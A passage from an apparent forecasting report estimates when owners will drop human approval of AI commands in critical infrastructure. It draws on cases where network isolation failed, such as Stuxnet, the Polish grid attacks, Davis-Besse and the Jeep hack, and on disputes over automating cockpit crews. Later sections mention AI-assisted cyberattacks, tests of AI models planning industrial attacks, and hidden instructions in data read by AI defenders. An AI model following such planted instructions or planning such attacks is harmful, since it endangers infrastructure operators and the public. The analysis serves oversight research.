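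Network segmentation had mixed results in Poland. At the smaller heat plant, the attackers failed on two occasions to log in to the main firewall, but they were already inside by another route. At some of the farms, operator computers that did not use the usual default administrator password were undamaged. According to CERT Polska's reconstruction, the attackers' route to the heat plant did not pass through the grid operator's SCADA system, which the serial-link rule was meant to protect.

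Owners can also restore separation after losing it. Europe's share of the hosts Censys counted fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Those shares imply a drop from about 47,000 hosts to about 43,000, while the world total rose. Censys mentions European security rules as a possible factor but says its data cannot establish the cause. In Belgium, exposure on Modbus, a common industrial protocol, fell 42% during 2025, which Umbelino considers consistent with a deliberate cleanup. A reference class that treats every broken assurance as permanent would leave out these reversals.

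The evidence that ordinary plants stayed fully isolated for decades is mostly hearsay. Ferguson insisted that isolation was possible, and Byres had heard that it existed at reactors, but such claims need inspections to support them. McGurk's assessors did inspect, and they found no example of full isolation.

### The cases nobody hears about

The published cases overstate the rate of failure because years without a breach are rarely written up. They also leave out some failures. GAO quoted an estimate by the director of the CERT centers, which collect reports of computer attacks, that as many as 80% of security incidents went unreported because the victims saw no sign of them, did not recognize them or preferred to keep quiet. The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant nearly went unrecognized. Contractors were working there that day, so the company blamed an engineer's mistake and reported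 the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 separation assurances fail, and that 20% of the failures and 2% of the successes are published. The public record would then contain 60 failures and 14 successes, an apparent failure rate of 81%. If 700 failed instead, the record would contain 140 failures and 6 successes, an apparent rate of 96%. A forecaster with a dozen published cases could not reliably tell 81% from 96%, and so could not tell whether the true failure rate was 30% or 70%.

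Systematic inspections avoid part of the problem because assessors record the result whether or not they find a fault. McGurk's testimony therefore deserves more weight than any number of famous attacks, despite its missing details. The internet scans have the same advantage for the connections they can detect.

### The cases that can be counted

A case counts here only if there was an identifiable commitment or design meant to keep a system isolated, and there is some evidence of what happened to it. This excludes the Ukrainian attacks, the Australian sewage case and the American water systems, where systems clearly failed but the assurances are unclear. McGurk's sites are counted as one group because he gave no site-by-site results, and their only assurance is the general belief in isolation that Byres was arguing against.

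Four of the six remaining rows concern a specific barrier at working sites. Three of those barriers failed and one held. This 75% failure rate is not a usable base rate because it comes from only four cases, three of them from the same day in Poland. Only two rows have a known delay, which is too few to calculate an annual rate.

The three failures were also the work of attackers. None of the six rows records an owner who promised to keep outsiders from commanding its equipment and later gave them permission. The engineers GAO described could control a process from the business network, so owners did build command paths, but GAO did not record whether those owners had promised not to. The industrial cases therefore give good reason to doubt any statement that a system has no outside connection, but much weaker reason to predict that an owner who now requires human approval of an AI's commands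 will drop the requirement.

| Case | Assurance and its scope | What happened | Delay | Type of path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens notice, 2011 | Siemens advised customers to follow its protective measures or use an air gap | Siemens withdrew the air-gap advice | Under 1 year | None; no particular site | Advice withdrawn |
| US sites assessed by 2011 | Widespread belief that operations networks stood apart from business networks | McGurk reported no separated network in hundreds of assessments | Unknown | Data links at least; command paths unknown | Failed as a claim of no connection |
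| Natanz, 2010 | The plant kept its control network off the internet | Stuxnet crossed the gap and damaged centrifuges | About 3 years from the start of large-scale enrichment | Command path, probably by removable media | Failed under attack |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Many sites divided their internal networks into segments | Attackers with administrator rights crossed the segments and disabled controllers | Unknown | Remote access that became a command path | Failed under attack |
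| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | A private mobile network kept the controller off the public internet | Attackers came in from a wind farm and stopped a turbine | Unknown | Remote access that became a command path | Failed under attack |
| Polish serial-link rule, 2025 | The grid operator allowed only serial messages between its own network and the farm's controller | The attackers' known route went around the operator's SCADA system | No known failure | None found | Held within its narrow scope |

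## Checking past assurances in aircraft, ships, cars and reactors

Aviation and nuclear power offer precise written promises and deliberate transfers of authority, which the power and water record mostly lacks. Regulators in both industries certify some kinds of separation, so a maker or owner has to satisfy them that the separation works. The cars and the warship described below had no such requirement, and their designers separated the computers only as far as custom or convenience suggested. Aviation also has a long record of disputes over whether automation should take over a person's job, an issue closer to this report's main question than whether two networks are linked.

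### The Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 has three groups of networked computers. One flies and navigates the aircraft, another supports the airline's business, and the third gives passengers entertainment and internet access. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no rules that fitted this design, so it wrote special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular model. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) noted that the 787 allowed "new kinds of passenger connectivity to previously isolated data networks". The design therefore had to ensure that nothing done from the passenger group could alter or harm the other two, whether accidentally or maliciously.

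Airbus objected to the word "all", arguing that only physical segregation, without even a shared satellite link, could meet such a rule. It said this was not viable because some communication is always necessary, and asked for a rule that allowed remaining weaknesses if an assessment found them acceptable. The FAA agreed that the rule left no allowance for harm but kept the wording. It also replied that existing technology could share resources without letting unauthorized users interfere. The FAA therefore allowed the isolation to end, but required that the connection do no harm.

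Boeing gave the public a simpler account than the FAA's. Redmond Channel Partner's *Will Boeing's 787 Be Safe from Hackers* (2008) quotes a Boeing spokeswoman who said that the aircraft's electronics "are not connected in any way to the Internet". That is compatible with the FAA's description only if "connected" has a narrow meaning, so a forecaster judging whether the assurance later failed would do better to use the FAA's text.

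Seven years later, the GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2015) listed the protection of aircraft electronics among the FAA's cybersecurity challenges. According to the extracts in Homeland Security Today, aircraft in flight had historically been isolated units, and firewalls now protected the cockpit from users in the cabin. All four cybersecurity experts who discussed those firewalls with GAO said that they could be hacked like any other software. The experts' condition, quoted in SecurityWeek, was that the cabin and cockpit systems shared wiring or a router and used the same internet protocols. Their claim was based on firewalls in general, not on a test of an airliner.

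Five years after that warning, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* found no reports of successful cyberattacks on the computer systems of commercial airplanes. By then, the 787 had been in service for about nine years. The review also found that the FAA had not fully implemented key practices for overseeing this risk, so the absence of reports may partly reflect a lack of scrutiny.

Meanwhile, the older custom of isolating aircraft electronics from outside networks has been ending one model at a time. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2010) extended similar requirements to the Boeing 747-8. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* covered a company that was modifying 747-400s, a type from the late 1980s, to connect their "previously isolated" electronics to outside networks. Owners chose to give up this isolation, and a regulator approved each step.

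### Cars

Carmakers had no comparable rule. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher and colleagues tested a car with two internal networks, one for critical parts such as the engine and brakes. Using a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port, they could stop the engine, disable the brakes or brake individual wheels, whatever the driver did. They also reprogrammed a component connected to both networks to pass messages from the less critical network to the critical one.

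Critics replied that someone already inside a car can do plenty of damage without a laptop. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, from the same group, answered them in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011). They took control of a car through mechanics' tools, the CD player, Bluetooth and, at long range, the cellular connection.

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep Cherokee over the cellular network while a journalist who had agreed to the demonstration drove it on a highway. The Jeep's entertainment computer could reach the control network only through a second chip, so they rewrote that chip's software. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Carmakers had added the cellular link for entertainment and assistance services, but in these designs it also provided an unintended way to send commands to the car.

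These experiments covered only a few car models, and they showed what an attacker could do without measuring how often attacks happened. They are still better evidence than most of the industrial record, because the researchers sent commands and watched the brakes and engine respond.

### USS Yorktown

On September 21, 1997, the cruiser USS Yorktown lost propulsion off Virginia. The ship was the test bed for the Navy's Smart Ship program, which used ordinary PCs running Windows NT so that a smaller crew could operate the ship. GCN, a trade newspaper for government computing, broke the story in *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998). According to a Navy memo quoted in the article, someone entered a zero into a database, the software tried to divide by it, and the resulting overflow crashed the consoles and control units across the ship's network.

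The participants disagreed about nearly everything else. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced ship control systems for the Navy, blamed Windows NT. Ron Redman, a Navy technical manager, also said that NT had caused shutdowns aboard the ship. In GCN's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998), Captain Richard Rushton, who had commanded the ship, insisted that NT was never the cause and that individual programs were at fault. The official leading the Navy's inquiry was leaning toward the same view, and Microsoft agreed. A later GCN story (1998) traced the zero to a petty officer who was trying to correct the reading for a closed fuel valve.

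The newspaper first reported, citing DiGiorgio, that the Yorktown had to be towed into port. In the paper's *Letters to the Editor* (1998), DiGiorgio denied saying this, and the editors stood by their story. Rushton said that the ship returned on emergency power. The Navy said the stoppage lasted about two hours and 45 minutes, and DiGiorgio spoke of two days of repairs at the pier, so both figures could be correct.

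Two facts from the Navy's own officers matter more for forecasting than the choice of operating system. One bad value spread through the network and stopped the engines. Rushton also said that his team had intentionally left out the data checks found in finished systems, because it had built the controls quickly and accepted the risk. The Navy, as owner, gave general-purpose computers operational authority before they had proved reliable. This broke no assurance, because nobody had promised to keep such computers away from the engines. The main question is when owners will do much the same with AI.

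The failure did not stop the program at first. A year later, Rhea (1998) reported in *Smart ship* that the Navy would install the system on the other 26 cruisers of the class. According to Walsh, in *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'*, the first installation took 70 weeks instead of nine. The Navy and its contractor then cut the contract from 27 ships to at most eight, and the Navy scaled down the design and kept the old copper data loop. Walsh attributes these cutbacks partly to the Yorktown accident, but most of the details in the article concern delays, faulty software and cost. A forecast in 1997 that the accident would end the program would have been wrong, as would a forecast in 1998 that all 27 ships would be converted.

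### The worm at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, is a useful case because it had both customary and required separation. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm got into the plant's network. According to an information notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003), the Safety Parameter Display System, a screen that gathers the plant's most important readings, went down at 4:50 p.m. for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer was down by 5:13 p.m. and stayed down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The worm did not affect control or protection functions.

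OODA Loop (2003), relaying an investigation by the news site SecurityFocus, reported that plant staff had believed a firewall protected the network. The company did have a firewall between its network and the outside world that was set to block the worm's traffic, but a consultant's leased data line joined the company network behind it. The NRC had warned plant owners about such lines eleven months earlier, and the company's IT staff dealt with the warning without telling the engineers who ran the plant's computers. The company installed a second firewall, between the corporate network and the plant, only after the incident.

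The NRC said in a separate press release (2003) that its regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated from other systems or only able to send data to them. That rule didn't cover the computers the worm disabled. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators used them to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, but that they were not formally safety equipment. The display also had an analog backup, which the worm could not affect.

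Markey (2003), a member of Congress writing to the NRC's chairman, questioned this distinction and asked why the plant ran the screens if they had no bearing on safety. The objection has some force, because an operator with wrong or missing readings may take the wrong action. The reactor contained no fuel that day, so nobody learned how well the operators would have managed without the screens in an emergency. The incident was also a weak test of the required separation, because Slammer infected only a particular Microsoft database product and would have left other equipment uninfected with or without a regulation.

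### Kudankulam, 2019

In late October 2019, reports spread on Twitter that malware had infected Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear plant. The plant denied this on October 29. The Washington Post's *An Indian Nuclear Power Plant Suffered a Cyberattack* (2019) quotes its claim that Indian nuclear plants "are stand alone and not connected to outside cyber network and Internet". The next day the plant's parent company confirmed that malware had infected an internet-connected personal computer in the administrative network. POWER's *Malware Discovered at Nuclear Plant in India* (2019) reports that the company had known about the infection since September 4.

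The denial's broad claim, that the plant as a whole had no outside connection, lasted a day. The authorities have never withdrawn its narrower claim, that nobody could attack the control system because it was isolated. On November 4 the plant repeated that its critical systems were "air-gapped and impossible to hack", according to Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019). The Department of Atomic Energy's *Cyber Attack on KKNPP* (2019), an answer to parliament, then reported that investigators had found the infection only in the administrative network, and that the control system had no link to that network.

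The investigators came from that same department and from India's national computer emergency team, so the narrow claim depends on the government's own account. Pukhraj Singh, the former intelligence analyst who made the breach public, alleged that the attackers had deep access to the plant's network but later acknowledged that he did not know whether the control systems were compromised. Samuel and Sharma (2019), in *Kudankulam*, thought the extent of the breach was hard to assess and expected that it would never be disclosed. They also cited Stuxnet as an example of attackers crossing an air gap, so "impossible to hack" was too strong even if every fact in the parliamentary answer is right.

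### Why the gauges were connected first

At both reactors, the computers that people used for information were exposed, but the equipment that shuts the reactor down was untouched, according to official accounts. Part of the reason is that many people outside the control room want a plant's readings, including engineers, managers and regulators. A question in Markey's letter suggests that the display system at Davis-Besse was a response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and sent its readings to the NRC's operations center in real time. Hardly anyone outside needs to communicate with a reactor's protection system, which gets its data from its own sensors.

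The rules also favor connecting equipment outside the safety category over connecting protection systems. Non-safety equipment can run on commercial software and connect to an office network without breaking the separation rule. Connecting a protection system would bring little benefit and require a lot of proof.

General AI models will probably follow a similar order, reading plant data long before anyone gives them access to a protection system. This is only partly reassuring, because the main question is about the ordinary control that falls between the two, such as starting pumps and moving valves. An owner who trusts an independent protection system may be more willing to give a model level 5 authority over everything else.

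### The difference certification makes

The results seem to differ clearly by type of assurance. The FAA's condition for the 787 and the NRC's rule for safety systems have no publicly known failures in these cases. The internal networks of the tested cars failed, as did the supposed firewall at Davis-Besse and the broad claim at Kudankulam.

Certification probably explains some of this. It puts the claim in exact words and makes a named company responsible for proving it. It also makes changes visible: a company that wants to connect an old 747 has to apply, and the notice becomes public, whereas a worm exposed the consultant's line at Davis-Besse.

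Other explanations are harder to rule out. The certified promises were narrower, which made them easier to keep. The 787 condition allows connections and forbids harm, so an event could disprove a claim of isolation without violating the condition. Regulators also certify where accidents would be worst, and owners there might have been careful anyway. Independent researchers can buy a car and attack it for months, which they can't easily do with an airliner or a reactor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Lessons from the cyberattack on India's largest nuclear power plant* (2019) counts more than 20 known cyber incidents at nuclear facilities since 1990. Some were only software bugs or badly tested updates, but they show that strict regulation didn't prevent incidents everywhere on a site.

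Certification also governed how isolation ended in aircraft, rather than preserving it. If AI follows this pattern, regulators in certified sectors will eventually permit some AI control under written conditions, and forecasters will see the applications in advance. A small water utility could make the same change without public notice.

### The flight engineer

In three aviation disputes, people had to decide whether to give automation authority over work that a trained person was doing.

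Early jet airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. Smaller jets with two-person crews entered US service in the mid-1960s, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted three people in the crew. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in February 1968 and, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, had to fly its 737s with three-person crews until 1981.

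In August 1980 the FAA certified a larger jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. ALPA objected strongly, and President Reagan appointed a task force under an agreement that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) set out both sides' arguments in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. The union's side argued that a third crew member eased the pilots' workload at busy times, watched for other aircraft and could help if a pilot collapsed. It also argued that automation was less reliable than its makers claimed and often added work. Manufacturers and airlines answered that the automation had proved itself, that a third person with little to do became bored and distracting, and that two-person crews had at least as good a safety record.

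The task force unanimously supported two-person crews. It concluded that adding a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety" on the DC-9-80 or the upcoming Boeing 757 and 767.

In 1980 US airlines made more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident, and two-person crews flew about 42% of scheduled departures. That is roughly 1.7 million flights, which at 95% confidence puts the risk of a fatal accident with a two-person crew below about 1.8 per million flights. But three-person crews had no fatal accidents that year either, so the 1980 record can't show which crew size was safer. The longer record, covering some fifteen years, was stronger evidence. It existed because regulators had let smaller aircraft fly with two-person crews first. AI control might build its record in the same way, at minor sites where a mistake would do little harm.

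McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever arrangement they were used to. A survey of dispatchers who have never worked with an AI agent may likewise reflect what they are used to more than the agent itself.

### Automating the air traffic controller

In 1981 the FAA also set out to automate decisions in air traffic control. Its *Automated En-Route Air Traffic Control (AERA) Concepts* (1981) promised fuel-saving routes, more productive controllers and fewer errors. The software would first warn controllers of conflicts between aircraft and help them plan, which is level 2 on the authority scale. Later it would resolve routine conflicts and carry out the solutions itself, and the final stage would be full automation.

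The first stages were to run on a new computer system, the Advanced Automation System. GAO's *FAA's Advanced Automation System* put its cost at $3.2 billion and reported that installation would start in 1991. GAO's 1985 report *Key Aspects of FAA's Plans To Acquire the Multi-Billion Dollar Advanced Automation* had warned that the FAA would not finish simulating the automated functions before writing them into a contract.

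Congress canceled the system in 1994 despite a favorable cost-benefit analysis, according to *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an analyst who worked on it. *Back To The Future*, from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, describes a problem with the plan itself. The FAA meant to merge about 180 terminal facilities into some 23 centers, but it would still have needed several large facilities staffed by human controllers as backups. That need, and the higher pay controllers earned at busier sites, reduced the expected savings. The federation has an obvious interest in this account, but any owner who must keep people ready to take over saves much less by automating their work.

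Controllers eventually got software that predicts conflicts, but in 2026 they still make the decisions and give the instructions. A forecast of automated control by 2000, based on the responsible agency's published 1981 plan, would have been too early by at least 25 years.

### One pilot instead of two

The dispute about crew size has since shifted from whether airliners need a third crew member to whether they need a second. Manufacturers have proposed long flights on which one pilot rests during cruise while the other flies alone, as a possible step toward a single pilot for the whole flight. A study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that letting one pilot rest during cruise would be as safe as keeping two at the controls. The problems included the lone pilot falling ill, the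 time a sleeping colleague needs to become alert, and the loss of a second person to catch mistakes.

EASA did not rule out that some design could make flying with one pilot safe, and research continues. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by NASA and the FAA that measured what pilots contribute in three crew configurations, partly to identify automation that might one day allow smaller crews. ALPA opposes smaller crews, and its *Aviation's Safeguard* says that two-person crews were introduced only after rigorous testing had proved them safe.

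Supporters of two-person crews in 1981 could cite years of airline service, but supporters of single-pilot airliners have no such record to cite because regulators don't allow those flights. General AI models in control rooms face the same obstacle wherever a regulator requires operating experience before granting authority, but not where nobody has to give permission, as on the Yorktown.

### What the cases add to a base rate

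An assurance that a person will approve every AI command is more like the three aviation disputes than like an air gap. Counting the years each aviation arrangement was under pressure gives a rate of transfer. United kept its third crew member for 13 years, from 1968 to 1981. Humans have kept making the decisions in US air traffic control for the 45 years since the FAA's plan, and the two-pilot cockpit has lasted for the 45 years since the task force reported. That is one transfer in 103 years, or about 1% a year and 9% over ten years. These figures only illustrate the method, because three hand-picked cases from a single cautious industry can't support a real estimate. Adding the Yorktown as a second transfer would roughly double the result.

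The figure is also a poor match for a question about the first operator. Some airlines flew jets with two pilots from the mid-1960s, and by 1981 United was one of only two carriers with 737s that did not. A forecaster in 1960 should have expected the first US airline to fly a jet without a flight engineer about fifteen years before the argument was over.

The table applies the same test as before, so it leaves out the Yorktown because nobody had given an assurance about it. The last three rows are about people's authority rather than network links.

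| Case | Assurance and its scope | What happened | Delay | Type of path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older airliners | By custom, flight electronics stood apart from outside networks | Owners and makers connected them, with FAA conditions | Over 30 years for the 747-400 | Data links and outside access | Given up by choice, with approval |
| Boeing 787, 2008 | The FAA requires that nothing in the passenger network can harm the other two | No reports of a successful attack on an airliner's computers by 2020 | No known failure | Connected, but no known command path from the cabin | Holds as far as anyone has reported |
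| Car tested in 2010 and 2011 | The design divided critical parts from others | Researchers joined the two networks and controlled the brakes | Unknown | Remote access that became a command path | Failed in tests |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | A second chip stood between the entertainment computer and the controls | Researchers rewrote the chip's software; the maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles | Under 2 years from the model's launch | Remote access that became a command path | Failed in a demonstration |
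| Davis-Besse plant network, 2003 | Staff believed that a firewall protected it | A worm came in over a consultant's line and disabled monitoring computers | Unknown | Data link | Failed |
| Davis-Besse safety systems, 2003 | NRC rules require isolation or send-only links | The worm did not affect control or protection | No known failure | None found | Held, in a weak test |
| Kudankulam as a whole, 2019 | Officials said that the plant had no outside connection | The operator confirmed an infected office computer | 1 day after the denial | Office internet link | Failed |
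| Kudankulam control system, 2019 | Officials said that it had no link to any outside network | Investigators found the infection only in the office network | No known failure | None found | Held, on the government's word |
| Third crew member at United, 1968 | Union policy required three people in the cockpit | United moved to two in the year a task force found two safe | 13 years | Transfer of authority | Ended after review |
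| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | People decide, although the FAA planned to automate | Congress canceled the computer system in 1994 | 45 years without a transfer | None | Still holds |
| Two pilots on airliners | Regulators require two | EASA found in 2025 that equal safety with one at the controls could not be shown | 45 years without a transfer | None | Still holds |

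## Identifying the economic pressures

The yearly cost of isolation had several causes, and only some of them favor AI control today. The *Electric Power Risk Assessment*, which the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee completed for the president in December 1996, found that competition, aging proprietary systems and cuts to staff and margins were leading US utilities to link "previously isolated networks". One utility told the committee that access to control-center data was worth the risk of an open connection to its corporate network. The committee interviewed only eight of about 3,000 utilities, so its findings explain utilities' motives better than they measure how common each practice was.

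### Cheap computers and smaller crews

The cruiser USS Yorktown, which lost propulsion in 1997, is also a well-documented case of savings from commercial computers. Route Fifty's *PCs let crew of USS Yorktown run a tight ship* (1997) reports that the ship had control consoles from the 1960s and that the Navy began installing a Windows NT network in October 1996. In *COTS guides design of USS Yorktown Smart Ship damage-control system* (Dizard, 1997), officials said they were pleased to have bought commercial technology instead of developing their own.

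The Navy's Smart Ship work cost $8 million, according to Nextgov's *Navy's 'Smart Ship' passes tests* (1997). The U.S. Navy's engineering report, *Smart Ship Impact on LPD 17 Design* (1997), put the reduction in yearly operating costs at $2.8 million. The crew's weekly workload fell by 30%, and the ship needed 48 fewer people, so the yearly savings were about $58,000 per position cut. Nextgov reported a much larger Navy estimate of $25 million a year, but this would mean saving more than $500,000 per position, which is hard to believe.

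Much of the saving may not have come from the computers. Of the 36 watch positions that the engineers said the ship could do without, they credited 20 to technology, including 13 in damage control, and 16 to new policies, such as combining jobs on the bridge. But they expected the technology to take 17 years to pay for itself. If that refers to the $8 million, the equipment saved only about $470,000 a year, a sixth of the total. The rest presumably came from reorganizing the crew's work, some of which the Navy could have done with the old consoles. A utility that reports savings from an AI trial may also have changed its shifts, so a forecaster should ask how much of the saving would remain without the AI.

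### Remote maintenance and fewer staff

Substations are scattered across a utility's territory, and sending someone to each one is slow. GE Vernova, which sells substation equipment, argues that utility staff need remote access to check the health of devices and notice problems early. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee found that utilities were automating substations partly to reduce staffing. An engineer could dial into a digital breaker and choose among six levels of protection without driving to the substation, but several of the utilities had put no access control on these devices.

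Vendors wanted access too. A major manufacturer of control-center software confirmed that its engineers could connect to every product it sold that had a dial-in port, often using a simple shared password that nobody had changed in years. At one utility, an intruder used a manufacturer's dedicated link to enter a chemistry-monitoring system in the nuclear division, then moved to an engineering network and altered the audit logs.

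Employment at US electric utilities fell about 4.5%, from 529,664 in 1986 to 506,068 in 1992. The committee described this as downsizing, so the drop reflects job cuts rather than difficulty hiring. Some utilities still resisted the pressure for remote access. In a later survey of more than 200 utilities, which Idaho National Laboratory reproduced, about a third listed having no dial-in access as a security measure.

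### A connection required by law

Electricity markets added a pressure to share information with competitors, which had little to do with saving money. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) Order 889, *Open Access Same-Time Information System and Standards of Conduct* (1996), required utilities with interstate transmission lines to publish their spare capacity and prices on the internet, so that rival sellers of electricity would see the same information as the utility's own traders. FERC expected this to cost each of 140 organizations about $189,750 a year, or $26.6 million in total. It gave them about six months, then allowed one more month before testing began, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *OASIS*.

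The order is a limited precedent for AI control. FERC had originally called the system "real-time" but dropped the term because most of the postings would not be in real time. Information also flowed outward from the control center to the public site, and in every case known to the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, the link between them was to be indirect and tightly controlled. The committee still considered the link a significant new point of exposure, and it expected the independent grid operators then being planned to need two-way traffic.

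Order 889 shows that a regulator can end a form of isolation across an industry within months. The equivalent for AI would be a market rule requiring responses faster than a person could approve them. Ordinary automatic controllers could meet most such rules, so even this would not necessarily lead operators to use a general AI model.

### When the vendor stops supporting a product

In 1996, some control centers still ran isolated mainframe systems that utilities had written in-house more than 20 years earlier. Utilities were increasingly buying standard networked products instead, which cost less and carried less risk of delay, but those that did so no longer had sole control over how long their systems would last.

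For example, Microsoft ended support for the Yorktown's new software, Windows NT 4.0, in 2004, about eight years after the Navy began installing it. The Navy retired the ship that year and so largely avoided the problem. But the owner of a power plant whose controllers last 10 to 15 years has to run unsupported software, pay for special arrangements or buy the vendor's next product, which may require a network connection that the old one did not need.

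An owner in this position connects the plant because the alternative has become expensive, not because they have decided that connecting it is a good idea. This historical pressure may carry over to AI most easily, because an owner can end up with an AI feature in the same way.

### Which pressures favor general AI models

An economic pressure can favor automation without favoring a general AI model over a narrower program. The rapid growth of data centers, for example, is a strong reason for better grid software but a weak reason to give a language model control. Grid companies need to study many requests for large new connections, which is office work at level 1 on the authority scale. They also have more to gain from routing power efficiently as spare capacity shrinks, but control centers already had software for this in 1996, when the committee listed load forecasting and optimal power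 flow calculation among the software's standard functions. Less spare capacity also makes a wrong command more harmful.

Small generators and batteries create more direct pressure to drop human approval. Approving one command for each of 200,000 home batteries, at ten seconds apiece, would take an operator about 556 hours. Companies that coordinate batteries on this scale must therefore let software act without a person reviewing each command. That software can be an ordinary optimizer, which would not count toward the main question. A general AI model becomes useful when devices from dozens of makers fail in ways nobody planned for, or when someone has to set the optimizer's targets. Under the terms set earlier, a model that chose those targets without approval would count. This seems a plausible early route to AI control, because the company would already have accepted that nobody reviews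 individual commands.

A shortage of operators favors general AI models in particular, because earlier automation left operators mostly with work that requires judgment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that many organizations that run critical services face staffing and budget constraints. Unions also have less reason to object to an AI agent that fills a vacancy than to the job cuts of the 1980s and 1990s, since the alternative may be overtime or an empty desk on the night shift. But a utility with few experienced operators also has few people who can supervise an agent or take over when it fails. In 1996 most utilities could fall back on manual coordination if they lost their control center, though at considerable cost. Doing so requires enough staff who know how.

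Vendor bundling could affect how fast AI control spreads more than any of these pressures. A utility that builds its own agent has to pay for the engineering, and its managers have to argue for the project. If the agent comes in an update to SCADA software the utility already owns, the price already covers much of the cost, and the utility may only have to decide whether to change a setting from "ask the operator" to "act and notify". Hundreds of customers could receive that option in the same month, so the typical utility might follow the first adopter much sooner than if each had to develop its own system.

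A vendor that bundles the feature could still set it to require approval. One that sells to hundreds of utilities has good reason to do so, because a single bad update could bring hundreds of complaints.

### Defense at machine speed

The cost-cutting that led to connected control systems has also helped create a security argument for AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar point in early November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that time, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin,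 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

In early December, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organizations (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It is less certain whether such attackers could go on to operate industrial equipment. The security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and Sabin reports that three of them produced complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 18% to 32%. The models received information about their targets and had to write a plan, which is easier than carrying one out.

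The argument for letting AI respond to attacks is that a person may be too slow. Siemens Energy, a supplier to utilities, says in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes. If the engineer on call needs half an hour to log in, waiting for approval means responding after the attack has succeeded. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI) advises organizations to automate core containment steps, including canceling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems. Security staff would review the actions afterward, as at level 5.

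However, the FBI does not say that an AI model should choose these steps. A fixed rule can disable an account or close a connection just as fast. In the same notice, the FBI says that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information must not be able to change system settings without human validation, because an attacker can hide instructions in what it reads. An AI defender has to read material that attackers control, such as network traffic and log entries. Together, the two pieces of advice support using simple rules for automatic containment, while an AI model investigates and a person approves anything more complicated.

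Britain's NCSC plans to build a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention. Individual organizations would control the agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, so each utility would presumably still decide how much its own agents could do.

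The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also argues that defenders can't copy the way attackers use AI. One likely reason is that an attacker loses very little when an attack fails, whereas a defender that mistakenly disconnects a pump controller may interrupt the water supply. The agency also found that the attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses, so ordinary precautions would still help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen AI agents make rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI wrote with the NCSC, includes strengthening systems and detecting threats among its suggestions for defenders. Defenders mostly strengthen systems before an attack, when there is time for a person to approve each change.

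Whether a defensive agent counts as controlling critical infrastructure depends largely on what it disconnects. Canceling an office password does not count, but isolating a router that carries customers' telephone calls probably does. Machine-speed defense could therefore produce an early "yes" to the main question in communications, where the network an agent defends also delivers the service. In power and water, the same agent could work for years on office systems without controlling live equipment.

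### What one control-room desk costs

The basic saving from replacing operators is the cost of staffing their desk. A desk that someone must occupy at all times needs cover for 8,760 hours a year, which takes about 4.9 people if each works 1,800 hours. At an assumed $150,000 per person, including benefits, the desk costs about $730,000 a year.

A blackout can easily cancel that saving in wages. If each megawatt-hour that customers do without costs them $10,000, a one-hour outage of 1,000 megawatts costs them $10 million. If replacing the operators raised the yearly probability of such an outage by 7.3 percentage points, the added expected loss would equal the saving.

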